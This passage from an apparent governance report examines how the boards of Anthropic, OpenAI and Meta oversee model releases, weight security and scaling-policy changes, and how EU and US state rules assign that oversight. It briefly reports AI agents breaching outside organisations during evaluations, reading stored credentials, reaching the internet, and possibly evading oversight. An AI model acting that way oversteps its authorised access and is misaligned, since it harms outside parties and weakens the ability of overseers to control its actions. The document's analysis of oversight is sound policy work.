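Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The company's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment described the trust more precisely, as a body that selects directors and advises the board and leadership. Selecting directors gives the trust real power, but that power takes time to have an effect.

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the tests were inadequate. They can tell Amodei or request an outside review of the latest Risk Report, but reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic need not wait for their comments before releasing the model. The trustees can also urge the four directors they elected to call a board meeting, where those four could order a delay. The directors might refuse, because they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders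 and are legally expected to use their own judgment. As a last resort, the trustees could replace the directors, but the new directors would have to learn the facts, meet and vote before Friday.

OpenAI's committee could hold the same model back for a week without threatening anyone's job. Anthropic's trust elects directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does, but it has no comparable power over a single release. It is better suited to dealing with a chief executive whose judgment worries the trustees month after month, because they can choose directors who will ask harder questions and remove him if necessary.

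A general veto over releases would not suit five part-time trustees. Thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair for a group that includes a central banker and a judge. A narrower veto might work, such as requiring the trustees to approve the first use of any model able to replace Anthropic's own researchers. That decision would be rare enough to allow weeks of outside advice.

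The board is the better place for a check on most releases, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the board's safety and risk committee no task. Anthropic could require the RSO to send the committee's two directors the test results five days before every major release. The board's leadership is less independent, since its chair, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The Standard reports that she also sits on the nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies, which allows Amodei to serve, because the trust meant to restrain executives elects a majority of the board.

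### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

The board's most important test in 2026 was the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

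Since 2023, changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have required the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so the directors should have voted on version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the company's reasons for the change but mentions neither a vote nor the trustees' opinion. If the trustees objected, they could have told the board and replaced directors, but they could not have blocked the change.

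Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

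These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Part of the pledge remains in an appendix about competitors. It applies if Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of all its researchers before its safeguards are ready. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor without strong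 safeguards is close behind.

Critics objected to that last case. Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The statement corrected a misreading, but the critics' main complaint was that the company no longer had to pause. A promise to stop is most useful when a competitor is close behind, because that is when executives will least want to stop.

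The competition argument still has merit. A pause that only hands the lead to a reckless competitor could make the world more dangerous, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge until such a competitor appeared, then asked the board for an exception. The directors would have had to judge evidence about a particular competitor instead of a prediction.

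Under version 2.2, directors could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, and if they were not, training or release had to stop. Under version 3.0 they have to judge whether going ahead is better for the world than stopping, which is much harder for people who rely on management for the facts. But the new version also gives them and the trustees a vote when Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is the risk that competitors already pose. GovAI sees some value in the new reports, because they let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risks unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

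Whether that vote happens depends on how executives describe the danger. Anthropic reports that its biology tests are inconclusive, so executives could honestly conclude that a model's own risk is acceptable without relying much on comparisons with competitors. The directors would then receive the report for information only, without a vote. It would be better if the board voted whenever staff could not rule out a catastrophic capability.

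### Three decisions in 2026

In the months after the rewrite, Anthropic limited the release of one model, suspended another and halted some of its own testing and training. All three decisions concerned development or deployment, so the policy assigned them to Amodei and the RSO. It required no vote by the board or the trust unless a decision depended heavily on marginal risk. The policy does not mention either model or record whether Amodei consulted the directors first. It requires Anthropic to explain how it decided to deploy certain internal models between Risk Reports, but does not require a similar explanation for a suspension.

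The first model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The policy distinguishes models that Anthropic has "publicly deployed" from those it has deployed internally, and a limited release is arguably neither. The RSO would have to decide how to classify the release, and the decision affects whether Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. The RSO also reviews deployment partnerships, and that review may be the more practical check on a programme of this kind.

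Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Each new partner makes misuse or a leaked password somewhat more likely, so later partners deserve as much thought as the first. The policy doesn't limit the number of partners, but a board could approve a limited release on the condition that management return to it before exceeding, say, 50.

The second decision was to suspend Claude Fable 5 after its launch. Executives should be able to do this at once, and the board's role comes afterwards. A suspension suggests that something in the original decision may have been wrong, and directors could ask what evidence staff had at launch and what they learned later. The policy would entitle directors to prompt notice if Anthropic confirmed a breach of the policy that posed a material safety risk. If staff had followed every rule and the model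 still needed suspending, no provision would require anyone to tell the board. The policy also sets no separate standard for putting a suspended model back into service.

The third decision followed incidents that resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company said in an August 31 post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Under the policy, Amodei and the RSO could order the halt and end it.

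The Risk Reports are too slow to keep directors informed about events like these. Each report may be up to 30 days out of date when published, and the next may follow six months later, so an incident could go unreported for about seven months. The trust's regular briefings might be faster. The notice rule suggested earlier for OpenAI would suit Anthropic just as well, with the safety and risk committee replacing the SSC.

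### After the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the corporate structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. New shareholders who wanted a faster release could not outvote the founders and had no say over the trust's four seats.

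Commercial pressure is more likely to come from inside the company and from its contracts. Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would still leave him about $4 billion. The company must also pay $69.8 billion within twelve months on its purchases and leases, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it can afford a delay, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice those payments, not including the money from the offering.

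On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that the systems were safe and would remain under human control. This promise goes further than the policy, which commits Anthropic to delay only in the circumstances described in the appendix. It is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus, from which thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

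The chief executive made this promise and could drop it without a vote. The board could make it harder to abandon by adding it to the policy, along with a definition of "confident" and a requirement that the safety and risk committee see the supporting evidence before the largest training runs begin.

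## Guarding and publishing model weights: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

A developer can lose control of a model's weights if someone steals them or the company publishes them. Either way, outsiders can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody can get every copy back. Directors need regular evidence of how well the controls against theft work, since a theft means that one has failed. If they also want a say in whether the company publishes weights, they need it before the release.

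Weights shared with a limited group can become public without the developer intending it. When Meta announced Llama, its first major family of language models, in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand.

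| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
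| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same state hackers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale suits directors because they don't need to know how encryption works to discuss which thieves the company should be able to stop. SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write down its requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

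Today's developers are hard to place on the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate because the information is not public. Anthropic's public commitments are the easiest to compare. The company promises to keep or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025, which are roughly SL3 against outside criminals but weaker against insiders. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace top specialists in designing biological weapons, or automate AI research, but does not commit to reaching that level alone.

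A thief might also want the methods that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A board that hears only about weights could miss the loss of the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

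Until 2026 Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. In May 2025 the company moved to ASL-3 as a precaution for the launch of Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model needed the stronger protections.

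Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One of the most important is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs the second person's approval.

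Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the size of the file. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example:

Time to copy = 1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ transfer rate

A thief could copy the whole weights file in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than 18 days if outbound traffic were limited to 10 megabits a second, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. The limit is less effective if the thief compresses the file first, and it does nothing against someone who carries out a drive. Anthropic called its version of the limit preliminary and expected to lower the permitted rate over time.

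Anthropic also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had expected to need. A director can follow that number easily, but it measures effort rather than whether anyone could steal the weights.

### Who counts as an attacker

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic changed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The list had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded every insider who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or who could request temporary access. Anthropic still had to protect the weights from its other employees, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies.

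Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that the danger from a model like Opus 4 lay in large numbers of people using it without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for defeating its filters than through theft. The second was that few employees could steal the weights, so employee theft added little to the risk.

The first reason is sound if the thief keeps the model, but weaker if the thief sells it or posts it online. The second depends on how many people could request access, which Anthropic has not published. In a company of 1,500, the exception would be small if it covered 30 people but very large if it covered 500. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often take over insiders' accounts. Two-party control reduces that danger but does not remove it.

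One could call the change a technical adjustment, and Anthropic described it as a "minor revision" to a footnote. Security teams regularly revise their assumptions about attackers, and a board that debated every revision would be doing the security team's job.

Suppose an engineer with approved access copies the weights and sells them. The theft would suggest that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard under the earlier wording, but it falls outside the standard under the new one. Anthropic's security controls might be identical in both cases, and the company has only changed which losses it is prepared to accept. That is a change in risk appetite, which ISO/IEC 38507 assigns to the board. Management would be responsible for choosing better controls against the same threat.

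The directors should have voted on the amendment, as they should on any change to the policy, but how much they discussed it is not public. A director who received a "minor" change to a footnote might have had no reason to ask questions.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, which makes it look as if the company could not meet the original. That impression may be unfair, since a final review often turns up vague wording. The directors could have settled the matter by asking whether the company met the old wording on the day it adopted the new one, and recording the answer.

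### What reaches Anthropic's directors

Under the 2025 policy, executives had to send their decisions on safeguards to the board and the trust "before moving forward". The 2026 policy does not guarantee the board that advance notice.

The 2025 policy also called for security audits, whose findings would go to management. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic had proposed that an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by executives, oversee security. Neither arrangement guarantees that directors see a bad audit, and if they don't see it, they have no chance to prevent a theft. The SolarWinds ruling suggests they would probably not be liable for a theft they failed to foresee, though newer laws on securing weights may change that.

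Anthropic's Risk Reports give the board some information. The public version of the February 2026 report has a section on weight security, but the section takes up only about two of more than 100 pages.

An incident in spring 2026 shows why the directors should hear about more than stolen weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so a report limited to weight thefts would have left the incident out, even though the contractors had some of what a thief would want, the use of a powerful model with fewer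 safeguards.

Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research limit what even the chief executive can do with internal models. This is sensible, but the chief executive cannot be the person who enforces the limits. The staff who enforce them need direct access to the board, and only the board should be able to grant an exception.

### OpenAI's protections for GPT-6 Astra

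Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for GPT-6 Astra, along with isolated testing environments and tighter limits on networks and tools. The company has good security reasons for withholding the details, but a director cannot judge the "enhanced" protections unless management explains which attackers they are supposed to stop.

Encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit between data centres, because a stolen file is useless without the key. But the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to copy them while the model is running, unless special hardware prevents it. The directors would want to know who holds the keys and what protects the weights in use.

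OpenAI also has to protect Astra's weights from its own models. During the July breach, agents read hundreds of the company's stored passwords and other credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. They are not known to have taken any weights. But an agent that has credentials and can hack resembles the sophisticated insider that Anthropic's standard left out, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenAI could tell the SSC whether its latest simulated thefts included an AI agent already inside the network.

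### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, on August 5, 2025. Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were out.

The usual tests of a released product would have been misleading, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model (train it further) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. For this reason, Anthropic had noted in May that a model with published weights might never pass Anthropic's tests against misuse. OpenAI therefore tried to remove the model's refusals itself, through fine-tuning, before publishing the weights.

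Researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with harmful requests, which removed most of its refusals. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it specialist data and taught it to use a web browser; for hacking, they trained it on security challenges. OpenAI reported that the altered model still did not reach the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework, and generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. It was slightly better at biology than other open models.

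OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached High. Outside experts examined the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions and rejected others. The method is a much better basis for publishing weights than an ordinary safety test because it measures what a determined attacker might get from them.

OpenAI's testing has limits, though, because it used the methods the company knew in 2025, and people will still have the weights when better methods arrive. A director should therefore ask how far below the threshold the altered model was, since a small margin might not last. Comparisons with other open models also need care, because if each developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps rising.

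There is no public record of OpenAI's directors voting on gpt-oss, though it could have been one of the two models that the SSC asked to delay. The board's power to reverse a release decision is useful for a hosted model, which the company can switch off, but the board could no longer reverse the release of gpt-oss once the weights had been uploaded.

### Meta's return to open weights

With Llama, Meta set itself apart from its rivals mainly by publishing model weights, but it withheld the weights of Llama's successor, Muse Spark, at launch in April 2026. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending the policy of releasing open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta also planned to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according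 to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

Muse Glimmer is a model with 30 billion weights that Meta made by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for people who want privacy, lower costs or the freedom to experiment. A law firm could use it to search confidential documents without sending them to anyone else. Researchers can examine the model directly, and customers don't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw it.

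Zuckerberg also thinks a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to Entrepreneur India's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Meta’s Muse Glimmer AI Model*. Nolan reports that he wants the US government to remove hurdles to American open models. If developers elsewhere publish strong models anyway, an American company that withholds its own may give up the benefits of publishing while preventing little harm.

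These are good reasons to publish a model like Muse Glimmer, which is much less capable than the best closed models. They are weaker for a frontier model, which could do more harm and has fewer open equivalents. Muse Spark 1.2 therefore deserved a separate decision. It is the version that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promised to open, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Not For Private Gain notes that Meta's models, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, have broken into other organisations' systems after the company left them in an environment without proper barriers. It is not clear which models were involved, but the directors had reason to ask how Muse Spark would behave on other people's computers, where Meta has no controls.

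Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on the old Llama licences, which restricted some uses. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably, so Meta gave up most of its legal control over the model as well as its technical control. Large companies would probably have obeyed restrictions like Llama's, though criminals would have ignored them.

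### Directors who disagree with Zuckerberg

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework left release decisions to senior executives after a central review and gave the directors no vote. Meta would not release a model it judged to be High risk until it had reduced the danger, and it would stop developing one it judged Critical. The board's audit and risk oversight committee covers cybersecurity and other major risks, but no known public rule requires its approval before Meta publishes weights.

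A vote would have less force at Meta than at most companies. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive. In 2025 he held about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13 per cent of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can elect or remove every director. This control comes from ordinary voting power under the company's charter, unlike Ken Moelis's approval rights, so a claim that the board had given up its authority by contract would not apply.

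The directors would still have some power if they disagreed with Zuckerberg. If a majority passed a resolution forbidding the publication of Muse Spark's weights, he would have to obey it as chief executive. He could replace the directors and have the new board reverse the decision, perhaps within days, but he would have to do so openly. Investors and regulators would learn that the directors had objected, and some directors might resign and explain why. Without a resolution, the directors could only complain after the weights were online.

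Zuckerberg warns against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, but Meta's decision to distribute it can rest with him alone. Requiring board approval would make him hear objections before deciding and would leave a record of them, though he would still control the company.

### Why publication should need the board's approval

The main argument for board approval is that a company can still publish a model's weights after a delay, but cannot take them back once they are published. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay costs users and the company $50 million in benefits, and that further tests might reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5 per cent chance that the tests would find the flaw and prevent the harm, since 0.5 per cent of $10 billion is $50 million.

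The chance may be far lower for a small model no better than others already online, and a delay would be wasteful. It could easily be higher for a frontier model that has just broken out of a test environment. Executives can estimate these figures, but outsiders would bear most of the $10 billion, while the company would bear much of the cost of waiting. Directors therefore have a reason to check the estimate before anyone acts on it.

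The resolution suggested earlier left every decision to publish model weights to the board. A company that publishes often could use a slightly looser rule. The board could let executives publish any model that stays well below Level 3 after hostile fine-tuning, with the board defining "well below". The directors would still decide whether to publish any model that came closer to Level 3 or had unclear test results.

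The board should also decide whether to publish a model's weights before the company publicly promises to do so. After Meta announced that it would open Muse Spark, a director who asked to wait three more months would have been asking Zuckerberg to break his word.

### The records a board needs

For custody of the weights, the directors need a regular report based on attempted thefts. An outside team should try to take a dummy file of the same size as the real one and send its results to the board committee and management at the same time. The report would cover:

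- a. which attackers the company aims to stop, which it leaves out, and any change since the last report;
- b. how far the testers got, and how long staff took to notice;
- c. how many people and AI agents can reach the weights, and which exceptions to the rules remain open;
- d. which outside companies or government bodies hold a copy.

A director does not need technical training to use these test results. If an alarm stopped the testers after six hours, when they had removed 40 gigabytes of a two-terabyte file, they had 2 per cent of the model and would have needed more than 12 days at that rate to take the rest. If they removed the whole file and staff learned of it from the testers' report, the committee should ask whether the company ought to be training a more dangerous model.

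Before a developer publishes model weights, its directors need a signed decision. The decision should identify the exact file by its digital fingerprint, so that staff cannot approve one version and release another. It should include test results after hostile fine-tuning, how far they fall below the danger threshold, and any objections from staff or outside reviewers. It should explain why hosting the model, or publishing a smaller one, would not provide most of the same benefits. The minutes should record each director's vote.

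## Rules that assign oversight: the EU code, US state laws and the White House Accord

Directors can ask for these records on their own initiative, but governments have also begun to make rules about who oversees dangerous models. The European Union's code of practice assigns this oversight to a particular part of the company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI developers' safety practices. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that their board committees would receive safety audits. None of these rules is known to require a board to vote on a training run or a release.

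### The EU code's four roles

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At the prices in the earlier example, such a run would cost about $14 million, far less than developers now spend on their best models. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

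The Act leaves the provider's internal organisation open. More detail is in a voluntary code that outside experts drafted as one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities:

- a. Oversight: supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risk.
- b. Ownership: managing the risk from day to day, including the response to serious incidents.
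- c. Support and monitoring: helping the owners and checking their work.
- d. Assurance: giving the overseers internal and, where appropriate, external evidence that the process is adequate.

The board fits most naturally in the oversight role. A company may give this role to the management body in its supervisory function, a European term for directors acting as supervisors rather than managers, or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. This flexibility helps companies with unusual structures. OpenAI could name its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic might argue that its Long-Term Benefit Trust qualifies.

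The code also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance. A specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee, handles oversight. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one executive outside those areas handles monitoring, and a head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance. A smaller company may give oversight mainly to a single director.

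Suppose a signatory wants to release a model that might help hackers. The head of research is responsible for the risk and wants to launch. A chief risk officer, who has no product to sell, checks whether the tests were done and whether the safeguards match the results. Internal auditors examine a sample of that work and report to the committee. The directors then have two sources of information besides the person who built the model, which is more than OpenAI's outside directors could rely on in 2023.

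This separation may be awkward for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan was its chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helped lead the research whose risks he was supposed to monitor. Anthropic could treat him as an owner of the risk and name someone else as the monitor, or argue that it meets the code's general terms in another way.

Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A committee could therefore treat a shortage of computing power for safety work as a possible breach of the code. OpenAI's Superalignment team had nothing comparable to cite when executives refused its requests.

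The code requires a security goal for model weights that identifies the attackers a company intends to stop, including insiders. This goal resembles the first item in the custody report suggested above. Anthropic signed the code two months after excluding insiders with access to the weights from its own standard, and its directors would want to know how management reconciles that exclusion with the code.

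For a board, the code's main weakness is that it assigns oversight without specifying what the overseers can stop. A committee could receive every report and still have no power to delay a launch. The timing of the risk process also suits deployment better than training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the process applies to major deployment decisions, such as putting a new model on the European market or significantly updating an old one. A dangerous internal experiment might end before either happens.

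### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the EU code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that assigns oversight. Meta rejected the whole code as too restrictive. TechInformed found no Chinese developers on the initial list.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not adhere to the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta could presumably do that without giving a board committee any role. Zuckerberg can replace every director, so the code would not have changed who makes the final decisions, but it would have given the directors a recognised reason to ask for safety reports.

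The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could presumably ask for the papers an oversight committee received before a release. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

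The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $46 billion of annual revenue, about Anthropic's rate in the second quarter of 2026, could face a fine of nearly $1.4 billion. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That gives directors a financial reason to have the company sign the code, and then to check that it complies.

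### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest requirements apply to developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

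These large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and review it at least once a year. It has to cover, among other things:

- a. how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it does about the danger;
- b. how it reviews those judgments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- c. how it protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders;
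- d. how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model that evades oversight;
- e. what internal governance ensures that staff carry all this out.

Item (e) does not mention the board. A developer could satisfy it with a committee of employees, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Item (c) requires the company to describe its security practices but does not set a level of protection, so a developer aiming for SL2 and one aiming for SL4 could both comply.

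One provision of SB 53 does mention directors. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers or violations anonymously, and it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company may withhold it from that person. Anthropic's quarterly update to its board on possible breaches of its policy therefore resembles an existing legal requirement.

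A quarter is a long time for directors to wait for a report during an incident. If a researcher had filed such a report at OpenAI on May 26, when agents first reached the internet, the directors might have seen it before the attack in July. If the researcher had waited until the server crashed on July 4, the report could lawfully have reached them in September or October. The rule prevents executives from blocking reports to directors, but it cannot replace a notice within 24 hours.

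SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't require them to send the same summaries to their own directors, so a state agency could learn about a dangerous internal model before the board does. Copying the summaries to a board committee would take almost no effort.

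New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed a stricter bill, but later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York does not appear to require the quarterly reports to directors.

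| Rule | Training computation | Cost of such a run in the earlier example | Revenue test for the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | None | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

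Illinois went further by requiring safety audits through SB 315, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out in its review of the state laws. An audit gives directors an outsider's opinion on whether staff follow the developer's published framework. That opinion helps the board only if it sees the full findings, so a careful board would have the auditor report directly to a committee, whether or not a statute requires it.

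A statute's FLOP threshold determines which companies must comply, but it would be a poor way to decide which training runs the directors see. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs a fifth as much as the run in the earlier example, and a large developer might do dozens in a year.

### When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A company that ignores its published safety policy may therefore be breaking state law, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked embarrassment.

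This could strengthen a *Caremark* claim. Suppose a framework promises that two people will approve every use of a model's weights. Staff suspend the rule for a month to finish a project, and a thief copies the weights. In the SolarWinds case, the court treated weak security as a business risk, and the directors won. Here, the plaintiffs could argue that the company broke SB 53 by suspending the rule.

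No court is known to have accepted this argument, so it remains an inference from the statute and earlier cases. The plaintiffs' best evidence of bad faith would be a report to the directors that staff had suspended the rule, followed by minutes showing that no director asked about it. If the company had lost only a $1 million penalty, that would hardly justify the lawsuit, but a large European fine or the cost of a stolen model might.

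A court could also reject the comparison with Blue Bell. Blue Bell had to follow food-safety rules, whereas SB 53 mostly lets a developer choose its own promises. A judge might see SB 53 as a disclosure law and hesitate to treat every broken promise as a breach of safety regulation. However, a court would find it harder to excuse directors who knew the company was violating its framework and decided to let the violation continue.

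A developer can change a commitment in its framework that it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it could loosen the framework, release a model under the new terms the next day and explain the change publicly almost a month later. The power to amend the framework is therefore nearly as important as the power to approve the release, and a board that leaves amendments to executives has little control over the developer's legal duties.

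### OpenAI's separate legal framework

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in those frameworks. Each additional promise is another way to violate the law, and a company can usually make the same promise in a different document at less legal risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the EU code. It still has its older Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes beyond the law. If OpenAI broke a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not violated the framework California requires.

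The legal framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It counts a risk as severe if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. OpenAI had a reasonable case for writing the legal framework as a separate document, since regulators use their own definitions and the company wants to revise its scientific methods without rewriting a legal document.

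The wording is looser on what OpenAI must do. OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts. It will consider every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, but need not do so if, for example, it plans to release a more capable one within a month. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. The Hugging Face agents arguably fit that description, though OpenAI could dispute whether a research prototype under test had been deployed.

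Two things limit the advantage of separating the documents. First, SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Second, the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, so California could argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework. OpenAI would probably answer that it cited the appendix as further reading and did not promise to follow it.

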